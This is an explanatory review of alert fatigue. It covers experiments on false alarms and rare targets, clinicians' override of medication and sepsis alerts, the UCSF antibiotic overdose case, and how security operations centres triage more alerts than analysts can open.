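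Misses had the effect Meyer predicted. Students whose system missed most faults watched the gauge more closely when it was silent and steered less well, but they responded to its few alarms as quickly as students with the perfect system did. False alarms had a wider effect. The system that gave them never missed a fault, so students could have safely ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Dixon and colleagues found that they steered badly even when the system was silent, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had seen signs of the same thing when tracking people's eyes during simulated drone flights. Frequent false alarms drew attention towards the instruments and away from other tasks.

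One explanation is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so they reduce trust in the whole system. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) describes an experiment in which sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red cue for "threat" and a green cue for "no threat". They learned after every image whether they had been right, which made both kinds of error equally visible. In one comparison, the green cue was correct 90% of the time for everyone, but the red cue was correct 95% of the time for some students and 75% for others. The students with the less accurate red cue gave the green one no weight, which noticeability alone can't explain. The researchers suggested that people may fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, and so stop relaxing as soon as they doubt the system.

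The direct harm of false alarms is therefore mostly to compliance, but they also partly defeat the alarm's purpose of letting people look elsewhere. Wiczorek and colleagues also found that, in every condition, students were less accurate using the image and the cue together than they would have been by following the cue blindly. They gave the cue too little weight, even when it was right 95% of the time. Human review doesn't always improve on a good signal, and whether it does depends on what the reviewer can see that the software can't.

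### Overlooking what is seldom there

Even someone who looks into an alert can miss the problem. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people search much less accurately when their target rarely appears. According to an Association for Psychological Science feature, volunteers scanned mock X-ray images of baggage in which targets appeared at different frequencies. When targets were scarce, the volunteers spent less time on each image and missed more of the targets.

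Detection can fall steeply as items become rarer. In a game in which players screen luggage for 78 banned items, they spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the paper behind these figures, reports that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, and that this relationship accounted for about 92% of the variation between items.

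Some researchers doubt that rarity makes people fail to see a target. They found that volunteers who could correct their last answer caught many of their own misses. In their view, some people notice the target but have already pressed "nothing here" out of habit. If so, the remedy would be to let people undo a dismissal.

How far this applies to alerts depends on the queue. Alert software raises the proportion of real cases among those a person reviews. At Michigan, 13% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis, far above the range where the game's players failed badly. In security, by contrast, many intrusion detectors would, on Axelsson's estimates, raise between 10 and 1,000 alarms for each real one, and the worst of these fall close to that range. Particular kinds of case can also be much rarer than the overall rate suggests. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers on the luggage game,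 points out that cancer is present in 0.5% to 1% of routine mammograms, but that any particular sign of it may be ten times rarer. Similarly, an analyst may confirm malware every day but see a particular method of stealing passwords once a year.

### What doctors say about their own alerts

People who work with alerts describe several of these mechanisms, and some that the experiments leave out. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors at 10 Australian hospitals. The doctors blamed irrelevant, repetitive or badly timed alerts, and rarely blamed the number of alerts unless several arrived together. One described getting up to 10 in a single encounter and being unable to tell which deserved attention. This agrees with the New York data, where alerts per visit mattered but yearly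 workload didn't.

The interviews, by contrast, suggest that workload does matter. Doctors who were usually unaffected said they felt fatigued on ward rounds, on after-hours shifts covering several wards, and when tasks had piled up. A yearly count of visits would not capture these periods. Some doctors also described becoming desensitised, including one who said that colour and lettering stop helping after an alert has appeared 20 times in a day. But such an alert is probably irrelevant on most of those occasions, so the doctor may have learned that it is useless rather than simply grown used to it.

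Newton and colleagues also found that alert fatigue takes different forms. Some doctors didn't notice alerts at all. Some recognised them from a title or layout and dismissed them without reading further, which they often considered efficient and did not experience as fatigue. Others read alerts carefully and found it exhausting, and a few of them eventually began dismissing alerts quickly to save effort. A doctor who dismisses an alert quickly may therefore have recognised it or may have given up on reading alerts carefully. In either case, the doctor judges the alert by its appearance and doesn't read any new information further down.

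Responsibility also affected how doctors treated alerts. They took alerts about discharge medication seriously because they were personally liable for mistakes. Alerts sent to a whole team got less attention because each member could assume someone else would deal with them. Doctors also clicked through warnings about drugs that a senior colleague had told them to prescribe. The senior colleague had already made the decision, and neither the junior doctor nor the alert had much influence on it. New doctors learned how to respond to alerts partly by watching colleagues dismiss them with irritation.

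General practitioners report similar problems, and their appointments are shorter. Gani, Litchfield and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care*, reviewed nine studies from five countries. In four of the studies, doctors said they could not process the number of alerts they received. One doctor described working through three or four of a patient's six or seven reminders, then leaving one about anticoagulants because it would take another five or ten minutes. If the software shows reminders in a fixed order, doctors who run out of time will skip the last ones, however important they are.

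The review also shows that some doctors rely on alerts. One said that because the reminders exist, "you can relax a little bit more". But doctors in the same Australian study had noticed that their prescribing software missed drug interactions listed in printed textbooks. A doctor who relaxes because of such software risks missing whatever it misses. By contrast, one doctor interviewed by Newton and colleagues considered his hospital's alerts so poor that he didn't rely on them, and said that they caused him no fatigue.

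Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, put numbers on complaints about a sepsis alert at a Pennsylvania hospital. The alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the record of an adult who met the criteria. Of 80 trainees who knew it, 62.5% said that it fired too often and caused fatigue. The researchers asked the 67 who found the alert or its companion treatment tool unhelpful to choose reasons from a list:

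- 75% said that it fired for patients who did not have sepsis.
- 69% said that it fired for patients whose sepsis the team was already treating.
- 67% said that it fired too often.
- 51% said that opening a record was the wrong moment for it.

The causes can't be ranked from these answers, because respondents could tick several and the researchers had written the options. Only 92 of 673 trainees replied, and annoyed ones were probably more likely to do so. The alert's design is more informative. Doctors could temporarily silence the alert by signing treatment orders in the companion tool or giving a reason why the patient needed no treatment. The screen didn't show this, and 45% of the trainees who knew the alert were unaware that they could silence it. The list of reasons did not include "already being treated", so a doctor treating sepsis correctly had no accurate reason to give and could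 see the same alert each time she opened the record.

### From students to trained staff

Unlike hospital records, the laboratory studies can show cause. In the New York clinics, the clinicians with the most reminders may have differed in many other ways. In the gauge experiment, the researchers set the number of false alarms and assigned students to each system, so the false alarms caused the slower responses. The experiments also show that people don't need to be tired, careless or badly trained to respond this way, since the effect appeared in less than an hour of ordinary testing (80 trials of 30 seconds each).

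Their numbers don't transfer to hospitals, however. Faults occurred in half of the trials, far more often than sepsis occurs among hospital patients. The students knew which kind of error to expect, and the screen showed them after each trial whether they had been right. Hospital staff seldom get such feedback. A nurse who dismisses an alert may never hear that the patient later developed sepsis, so her sense of how often the alert is right may rest on a few memorable cases. The students also had only one gauge to consult and little to lose, whereas a nurse can examine the patient, ask a colleague or call a doctor, and may be held responsible for a mistake.

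Training may help, though the evidence is thin. Work from Wolfe's laboratory suggests that brief retraining could help airport screeners adjust how they search, according to the Association for Psychological Science. The more senior Australian doctors said that alerts tired them less than when they were junior, because they could tell more quickly what an alert meant. The interviews did not test whether experience had also made their responses more accurate.

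## What clinicians do with medication alerts

Prescribers override most medication alerts, and the prescription goes ahead as written. The override rate alone doesn't show whether they considered an alert or dismissed it out of habit, so researchers have also reviewed patients' records to check whether the overrides were right.

### From order to override

Suppose a doctor in an intensive care unit orders the anti-nausea drug ondansetron for a patient who already takes methadone. The ordering software checks it against the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies, and the dose against limits that may depend on weight and kidney function. Both drugs can delay the heart's electrical recovery between beats, which raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm, so a pop-up alert appears. The doctor can cancel the order, change it or override the alert. If she overrides it, the order goes to the pharmacy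 and then to the nurse who gives the drug.

The software may ask clinicians for a reason before they override an alert. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (Rehr et al., 2018) examines a large US teaching hospital where clinicians could override without explanation or choose a ready-made reason. Depending on the alert, the choices were "Benefit outweighs risk", "Does not apply to patient", "Patient tolerated before", "Per protocol", "Will monitor" and "Inaccurate warning". Clinicians who chose one of these could not add a comment.

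Other alerts require a response. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "hard stop" alert for primary care patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. "Hard stop" here means that the doctor had to accept the recommendation, postpone it to the next visit or give a reason for overriding it. Any reason on the list would close the alert.

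An order that triggers no alert may still be unsafe. Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing* (2021) describes a study that scored ordering systems on how well they detect unsafe prescriptions. In 2018 the average score was 98.4% for allergies but 33.2% for drugs unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis.

### How often prescribers override

The most recent pooled estimate is for drug interaction alerts, which warn that two drugs may be harmful together. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override an average of 79.8% of these alerts, with a 95% confidence interval for the average of 73.0% to 86.7%. Rates in individual studies ranged more widely, from 55.4% to 95.7%, so the average is a poor guide to what any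 one hospital will find. As of March 2026, the paper was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, and its figures could change.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies of all kinds of medication alert and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The newer estimate falls within that range, but this is weak confirmation because the two reviews probably share many studies.

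The table shows how the results differ by type of alert. The ranges come from the individual studies that Poly and colleagues list and don't always match the review's summary. "Appropriate" means that researchers who later checked the case agreed with the override.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
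| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Patient's age | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Clinicians override allergy alerts about as often as interaction alerts, but their allergy overrides are nearly always right. Override rates alone don't show this difference. A hospital could safely remove or correct many of its allergy alerts, but some of the interaction alerts that its clinicians override may warn of real dangers.

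### Whether overrides are mistakes

Estimates of how many overrides are mistakes vary so much that an average would mean little. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. If a hospital's clinicians override 798 of every 1,000 interaction alerts, that means about 26 mistakes at the lower figure and more than 700 at the higher one.

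Part of the spread comes from the standards researchers apply. In the study by Rehr and colleagues, a pharmacist and a research assistant read the patient's record and applied written criteria, and a physician settled any disagreement. The reviewers generally counted an override as inappropriate if the alert was accurate and relevant and could have involved harm to the patient. For allergies, this meant a true immune reaction to a drug the patient had not tolerated since. For interactions, it meant any risk of harm from the combination, however rare.

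That rule is strict, because a doctor who gives ondansetron with methadone breaks it even if she has weighed the risk and put the patient on a heart monitor. Rehr and colleagues found 15 interaction alerts that clinicians had overridden as "Inaccurate warning", and judged all 15 overrides inappropriate. Most involved the same heart-rhythm risk. The researchers acknowledge that intensive care clinicians may dismiss such alerts because they already watch their patients closely, but argue that some risk remains.

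Other studies are more lenient. According to Poly and colleagues, assessors typically compared the prescriber's stated reason with a list of acceptable ones, then checked it against the patient's record and clinical guidelines. Under this method, "will monitor as recommended" can be enough for an override to count as appropriate. The assessors usually agreed, with kappa values from 0.79 to 0.97 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But high agreement shows only that they applied the same rules consistently, and two teams with different rules could both have high kappa values.

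Small samples also widen the range. The 0% in the table for interaction alerts comes from the 15 overrides in the intensive care study. These were unusual because the clinicians had all chosen a reason that appeared in only 1% of the hospital's overrides.

Results vary even among larger studies. Poly and colleagues report that assessors judged 62% of drug-interaction overrides appropriate in Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, but only 12% in an outpatient study that Nanji also led. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that clinicians in the inpatient study overrode nearly 340,000 alerts over three years. Almost all overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate, while most overrides of warnings about kidney function or age were not. AHRQ cautions that the study covered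 a single institution with an older, home-built system.

The share of inappropriate overrides also depends on how many useless alerts a hospital sends. Suppose clinicians override 100 alerts and 10 of those overrides are wrong. If the hospital then removes 60 alerts that clinicians rightly overrode, the same 10 mistakes make up 25% of the remaining 40 overrides, although prescribing is no worse. A low share of inappropriate overrides can therefore reflect a large number of useless alerts rather than careful prescribing.

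Correct overrides can be a problem too, because they leave the cause of the false alert in place. In the intensive care study, clinicians were right to override 40 of the 48 allergy alerts they had marked as inaccurate. For example, one patient's severe reaction to seafood was recorded as an iodine allergy, which set off an alert for the heart drug amiodarone. Yet staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy records during the patients' stays, so the other false alerts could return with the next order. The hospital's previous software had let prescribers delete a wrong allergy while overriding the alert.

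### What a reason code records

Most reason codes reveal little about whether an override was careful or careless. O'Sullivan and colleagues say that "Will monitor", one of the most common reasons, gives limited insight into alert fatigue. A doctor who has read the alert and plans daily blood tests would choose it, and so would a doctor who wants the pop-up to disappear. The code also records only an intention, so finding out whether the monitoring took place means checking the patient's record for test results.

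The available options limit the information further. The reasons recorded in the studies that Poly and colleagues list include "Unknown" and "Other" with nothing typed beside it. As with the Pennsylvania sepsis alert, a prescriber may find no option that matches her real reason.

"Inaccurate warning" looks more informative because others can check whether it is true. Rehr and colleagues found that clinicians used it for 268 of 26,501 overrides, and only 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode an alert ever used it. Even the clinicians who used it most gave other reasons for more than half of their overrides, which suggests that they chose it deliberately. But the researchers examined 93 of the "inaccurate warning" overrides and judged only 61 appropriate by their strict standard.

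Samal and colleagues studied a blood-pressure alert in a randomised trial at 15 primary care clinics. The alert appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 742 times (59.6%). In 650 of those overrides, they chose a response promising to repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. The researchers took this as a sign that the doctors had read the recommendation and had sensible reasons to wait. That is plausible, since the alert appeared when the doctor opened the record, often before the examination. But choosing one of these responses was also an easy way to close the alert, and the click doesn't show whether the doctor followed through.

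The 98 comments that doctors typed are far more useful than a count of "will review chart". Some recorded that the patient had reacted badly to the recommended type of drug, did not have kidney disease, or had normal blood pressure when measured again. Some doctors said they weren't the patient's regular physician. One comment was "x". A manager could use most of the comments to correct the alert's rules or send the alert to someone else.

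The trial also shows that alerts can influence doctors who override them. Doctors who received the alert ordered treatment in line with its advice for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% for doctors who did not receive it, although many of them closed the alert and ordered the drug separately. Their patients' blood pressure also fell significantly more. However, the alert opened with its orders already ticked, and Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor seemed to have ordered a drug through it by accident. One patient discovered the error when a drug they had never taken appeared on a visit summary.

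### Harm to patients

Few studies of overrides track what happened to the patient. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes. Of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, five looked at adverse drug events, and all five associated inappropriate overrides with more of them. Rehr and colleagues did not measure harm. An "inappropriate" override is therefore usually one that could have harmed the patient, and it is unknown how often these overrides caused harm.

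The publisher Pharmaceutical Press describes a US analysis of 279,476 prescriptions that had set off an alert. The analysis estimated that the software had probably prevented 402 adverse drug effects, 49 of them potentially serious. That is about one effect prevented for every 700 prescriptions with an alert, and one potentially serious effect for every 5,700.

In a study of antibiotic prescribing summarised by AHRQ, many overdoses reached patients and caused symptoms. The researchers used the results to remove some useless alerts. AHRQ's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a regularly updated guide, acknowledges that few studies count the injuries from alert fatigue, and relies partly on individual cases. The best known of these is also an antibiotic overdose.

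### The San Francisco overdose

In 2013, staff at the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy about 39 pills of the antibiotic Septra when he should have had his regular dose of one 160 mg pill. The boy had a rare genetic disease and was in hospital for a colonoscopy. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, investigated the case and made it the core of his book *The Digital Doctor*.

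*Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015) describes a dosing error that began when a pharmacist told a resident (a doctor in specialist training) to change her original order to 160 mg. The order form accepted doses in either milligrams or milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and it kept the unit used in the last entry. The resident typed 160, meaning milligrams, but the form recorded 160 milligrams per kilogram. For a boy of about 38.5 kg, that came to 38.5 pills.

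The software issued an alert about the excessive dose, but the resident confirmed the order anyway. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to AHRQ. Wachter told WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine* that physicians received 30,000 to 40,000 medication alerts a month, presumably across the whole hospital.

The order then returned to the pharmacist, who also passed an alert and approved it. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) reports from a talk by Wachter that the staff saw what they expected to see. The number 160 was correct, and they overlooked the unit beside it. A pharmacist who has just asked for a change to 160 is especially likely to make this mistake. A robot then packed the pills in sealed, bar-coded packets, so no pharmacist had to count out 39 pills by hand.

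A nurse covering a ward she didn't know well was the last person who could have stopped the dose. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to her. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided not to. When she scanned the first packet, the system confirmed the dose of 39 pills. She wondered whether the boy was in a research study, and his mother had mentioned that he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure. Seegert writes that the nurse also ignored an alert, but The World's more detailed account says the scan reassured her.

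The boy swallowed all the pills. He later complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt numb all over, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He then had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

The Hospitalist attributes the repeated approvals to everyone's trust in the record system. This is only partly right, since the resident and the pharmacist trusted the order on the screen but distrusted the system's alerts and dismissed them. The nurse had no reason to make that distinction, because the software's check agreed with its order. Wachter told The World that people defer to technology because they are used to it being right more often than they are. He still thinks computers have made care much safer, as he said in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015).

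### Who decides when a prescriber dismisses an alert

When a prescriber dismisses a medication alert, the prescriber's own order stands, so the decision has not moved to the software. But the alert is supposed to change the outcome when the order is wrong, and it can't do that if prescribers treat every alert alike. An alert about a dose 38 times too high should lead to a different action than one about a slightly high dose. At UCSF, it was dismissed with the same click that the minor alert would have been. The hospital still had an alert, a record of the override and a name attached to it, but the alert had not worked as a safety check.

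The overdose also shows that prescribers don't always choose the dose they order. Nobody at UCSF chose 38.5 pills; the resident wanted one, but the order form supplied a unit that multiplied the dose. Overriding an alert keeps the order as the software recorded it, which is usually, but not always, what the prescriber meant. When the two differ, an override leaves in place a dose that came from a software setting.

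Further checks help only if each person judges the order independently. If a prescriber, a pharmacist and a nurse each independently catch 90% of dangerous orders, one in 1,000 reaches a patient. That rises to one in ten if the pharmacist and the nurse assume that the prescriber has already dealt with the problem. The real figures are unknown, but the UCSF case was closer to the second situation, since the nurse doubted the dose and then accepted the system's confirmation of it.

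Physicians and pharmacists still have a legal duty to judge prescriptions separately. In *Lovecchio v Rosenthal*, one of the cases in *Physician and Pharmacist Liability*, a cardiologist prescribed an 82-year-old man three times the typical dose of amiodarone. The pharmacist did not notice, and the man had a stroke four hours after the first dose. A jury awarded $1 million and held the cardiologist responsible for $750,000 and the pharmacist for $250,000.

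In another case, the pharmacist did receive a warning. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a woman who moved to a rehabilitation facility with a mistake in her prescription for digoxin, a heart drug. The doctor there correctly converted the wrong dose from milligrams to micrograms and ordered 625 micrograms a day instead of about 62. When the pharmacist entered the order, the software warned that it exceeded the maximum daily dose. Hospital policy was to call the prescriber, but the pharmacist overrode the warning without calling. A nurse copied the dose into the medication record, and the patient received ten times the intended amount and died.

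## How security teams choose which alerts to open

A security alert goes into a shared queue, where no particular person has to open it, whereas a medication alert appears to the person who wrote the order and requires a click before they can continue. Many security operations centres (SOCs) receive more alerts than their analysts can read, so the order of the queue and the number of analysts on shift determine which alerts are in effect dismissed unread.

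### From detection tool to closed case

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes how an alert reaches an analyst. Detection tools such as antivirus programs, firewalls and intrusion detection systems watch computers and network traffic and report anything that matches a rule or a known sign of attack. The SOC's central system, called a SIEM (security information and event management), puts these reports and ordinary logs into one format. It then links related events, often using rules written by the SOC's own staff, and gives each resulting alert a priority.

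A first-line analyst picks an alert from the queue and investigates, checking, for example, whether the activity is still going on and which programs were running on the server. Most SOCs have a playbook in which experienced analysts set out the steps for each kind of alert. If the activity looks malicious, the analyst escalates the case to a more senior colleague or an incident responder. Otherwise, the analyst closes it.

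How analysts handle a doubtful alert depends on who runs the SOC. At one small in-house centre, an analyst could ask the manager sitting three feet away. An analyst at a managed provider, which monitors other companies' networks for a fee, said his team was authorised only to notify customers, not to cut off a connection. Because they fear looking incompetent or incurring fines, staff at such providers tend to pass doubtful alerts on, which shortens the provider's queue but lengthens the customer's.

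### What ten analysts can open

Suppose a SOC has ten analysts, each with six hours a day for alerts. If a proper look takes ten minutes, they can open 360 alerts a day, or 12% of them if 3,000 arrive. To open all 3,000, they would have to spend 1.2 minutes on each, enough to read the title and severity label but not to find out who owns the machine.

Severity labels only partly help analysts choose which alerts to open. If the tools rate 600 of the 3,000 alerts as high severity, analysts who can open only 360 will miss 240 of them even if they open nothing else. Since all 600 have the same label, the analysts need some other reason to pick one over another, such as its age or how familiar it looks.

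The point in the queue where analysts run out of time acts as a second threshold. Unlike the threshold in the detection software, which stays the same until somebody changes it, this one moves every day without anyone choosing it, as these variations on the same SOC show.

| Day | Alerts opened | Share of all alerts | High-severity alerts unopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten analysts, ten minutes an alert | 360 | 12% | 240 |
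| Two analysts are off sick | 288 | 9.6% | 312 |
| A new rule adds 300 high-severity alerts | 360 | 10.9% | 540 |
| Difficult cases take 20 minutes each | 180 | 6% | 420 |
| Analysts hurry and take five minutes each | 720 | 24% | 0 |

An alert ranked 300th in the queue gets opened on the first of these days but not on the second, although the evidence and the score are the same. The difference is whether two other people came to work. The last row is the best day only if five minutes is enough to recognise an attack.

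The third row implies that a new detection rule can raise the share of attacks detected but lower the share that reach a person. Suppose that the tools raise a high-severity alert for 90% of attacks, and that analysts open 360 of 600 such alerts (60%) without knowing which are real. About 54% of attacks then reach a person. If a new rule raises detection to 95% but adds 300 high-severity alerts, analysts can open only 360 of 900 (40%), and 38% of attacks reach a person.

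Analysts also need to open an alert in time for it to be useful. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) cites the security company CrowdStrike's figure of 48 minutes for average breakout time, which is how long an attacker takes to move from the first machine to others. Ten analysts who spend ten minutes on each alert get through an average of one a minute, so an alert with more than 48 others ahead of it will wait longer than the average breakout time.

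The same SANS paper, which the vendor TandemTrace sponsored, calculates that a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts working eight-hour shifts without breaks to give each alert ten minutes. With six working hours per shift, it would need 125. Some SOCs receive far more alerts. In a survey of 20 practitioners by Alahmadi and colleagues, those who reported more than 100,000 alerts a day worked in centres with fewer than 20 analysts, or over 5,000 alerts per analyst each day.

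### What analysts mean by a false positive

Academics generally assumed false alerts were a serious problem, but an interview study found that SOC analysts did not consider them significant. Alahmadi and colleagues later investigated this disagreement through their survey and interviews with 21 practitioners at seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. One lead analyst said that 99% of his team's alerts were false positives, but that they still had to look at them.

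The software was working correctly when it raised most of those alerts. Analysts distinguished false alerts, where no security event had taken place, from what one of them called "benign triggers", where the rule matches correctly but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. For example, a rule that detects vulnerable versions of Java will fire constantly at a company that runs old software and has accepted the risk. Analysts may call both kinds false positives, though only false alerts are detector errors.

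A better detector would still put benign triggers in the queue, because it would lack the information that explains them. In one case, analysts spent time on heavy traffic from a customer to another company, then learned that the customer had just bought that company. Another team puzzled over a flood of unfamiliar network traffic until it found that colleagues had installed a new tool without telling anyone. The networking staff, who sat beside the analysts, didn't know about it either. An analyst at a SOC with government customers said that some network diagrams were classified, so the person judging an alert might never be allowed to see them.

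Some alerts come from bad rules. One customer sold a piece of furniture with "drop table" in its name, which is also a database command that attackers use to delete data. Every sale raised a database attack alert. The analysts couldn't switch off the rule because it also covered real attacks.

Analysts use several criteria to choose alerts, including severity labels. In the survey, 58% said they processed alerts according to their knowledge of normal activity on the network, 47% according to the severity rating, and 35% according to newly announced vulnerabilities. With 20 respondents, the gap between the first two figures is about two people, which is too small to show which matters more. The answers do suggest that people still influence which alerts get opened, at least where they know the network well.

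Analysts also judged alerts by their source, starting with the tools they trusted and thinking little of alerts that came without an explanation. One incident responder complained that alerts had one-sentence descriptions and that the detection logic was hidden because it was proprietary. This is the cry wolf effect applied to a whole product, so true alerts from a distrusted tool get less attention too. Some SOCs also judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards choosing alerts that are quick to dismiss.

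Analysts may find it hard to explain a good decision. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one SOC real alerts from their own queue, and asked whether each was a true security problem and why. The decisions were correct in 83% of cases, but correct justifications were rare. The analysts may have recognised patterns that they couldn't put into words, as experienced people often do. But the 83% by itself is weak evidence of judgement, because if most of the alerts were false, someone who called every alert false would also score well.

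### One centre's alerts, counted

Researchers have studied alert fatigue in SOCs, and *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) cites a 2025 review of the subject by Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri, Nepal and Paris. Few SOCs let outsiders analyse their alerts. An exception is the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, which has a nine-person security team and more than 17,000 users. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts from the centre's network monitoring software between April 2018 and July 2022.

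In the first half of that period the centre received about 134,000 alerts a day. From December 2020, with better rules, it received about 25,000. By then software was automatically blocking the most certain attacks. This handled 45% of the alerts and left nearly 14,000 a day for people. If all nine staff worked six hours on nothing else, they would have 14 seconds for each alert. Yang and colleagues did not measure how many alerts the team opened, but it can't have been most of them. With help from two of the centre's analysts, they worked out why the 14.4 million alerts of the later period had fired.

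| Reason | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt that failed | 3.9 million | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7.1 million | 49% |
| Unknown | 3.4 million | 24% |

The 0.01% represents only three successful attacks. One break-in produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts, and two other attacks produced the remaining 13. A member of the team would therefore have seen about one successful attack every six months, among some 2.7 million alerts that software had not handled. An attack that sets off a single alert can easily fall below the cut-off, while one that sets off a thousand is hard to miss if somebody is looking. The unknown group may also contain attacks that the team missed.

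The break-in with 1,101 alerts happened on 10 November 2021. At 03:42 the attacker reached a database on one of the centre's servers through an account with no password. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files and used the server to scan 250 outside computers, which raised the first alert. The server caused 1,100 alerts in three and a half hours, while an average machine on the network caused 0.14 in four hours. At 07:11 an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off. Ranking machines by number of alerts would have put the server near the top long before then.

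Its timing fits a pattern in the centre's incident reports, which go back to 2002. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but the team discovered most attacks during the working day, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m. Discoveries were most common on Mondays and least common on Sundays. The centre has staff at all hours, but fewer at night and at weekends, so the cut-off is probably higher then. Yang and colleagues found no evidence that attackers chose those hours deliberately.

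Of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, the monitoring software detected seven. The other four never entered the queue, so opening every alert would not have found them. They were discovered through the owners of the stolen accounts, or through other people and tools. In three of the four, the attacker had used a real user's account to steal a small amount of data or send a few phishing emails, which left little for a network monitor to detect.

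Ordering the queue by how rare the alerts are may also work better. The researchers added up the rarity of each type of alert for each machine on each day. On this score, all three attacks of the later period stood out from activity on other machines. Three attacks are too few to test a ranking method, particularly one that the researchers tried after they knew about the attacks. Rare activity can also be harmless. The most persistent "attacker" in the records, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking software and had not documented.

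The count comes from a single, unusual SOC. Researchers anywhere in the world may legitimately connect to its computers, so suspicious connections are harder to pick out than at a company that blocks outsiders. The count covers only network alerts, so the team's full load was larger.

### How many alerts nobody opens

The usual figures for the share of alerts that go unopened come from surveys that security software companies paid for, in which respondents reported the numbers themselves. Prophet Security, which sells an AI platform for investigating alerts, commissioned one in each of the past two years. Kohgadai's *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (2025) covers the older one, and Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) covers the newer. Crogl, another AI vendor, hired the Ponemon Institute for the survey in its *New Research Reveals Enterprises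 Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026). Vectra AI published its own survey, which TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026) summarises. TandemTrace sponsored BridgerWise Research's *AI in the SOC* (2026).

| Survey | Paid for by | Respondents | Alerts left unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgerWise Research, 2026 | TandemTrace | European practitioners | 24% |
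| Prophet Security, 2026 | Prophet Security | 250 | 28% |
| Prophet Security, 2025 | Prophet Security | Nearly 300 | 40% |
| Ponemon Institute, 2026 | Crogl | 649 in North America | 63% |
| Vectra AI, 2026 | Vectra AI | 1,450 worldwide | 63% |

The estimates differ partly because the surveys word the question differently. Prophet Security's surveys count alerts that nobody investigated, Vectra AI's counts alerts that remain "unaddressed", and BridgerWise Research's counts alerts that staff ignored or closed without investigation. Respondents could include or exclude an alert that software closed automatically, depending on how they understood the question.

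The average of organisations' unopened rates can also differ from the share of all alerts that go unopened. Suppose one company receives 100 alerts a day and leaves 10% unopened, while another receives 10,000 and leaves 70%. The average of the two rates is 40%, but 69% of all the alerts go unopened. Alert volumes do vary widely. In the newer Prophet survey, the median organisation receives roughly 100 alerts a day, but more than a quarter receive over 500 (Kohgadai, 2026, *State of AI in the SOC 2026*).

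There is also reason to doubt that people properly examine every alert that respondents count as investigated. BriefGlance's *AI Overload* (2026) reports that organisations in the Ponemon survey receive an average of 4,330 alerts a day. Investigating 37% of them, or about 1,600, at ten minutes each would occupy 44 or 45 analysts working six hours a day. Yang and colleagues note that SOC teams most commonly have between two and ten people. So either the respondents came from much larger teams than usual, or many of the "investigated" alerts were only glanced at or were handled by software. The share that a person examines properly may be smaller than any of these surveys imply.

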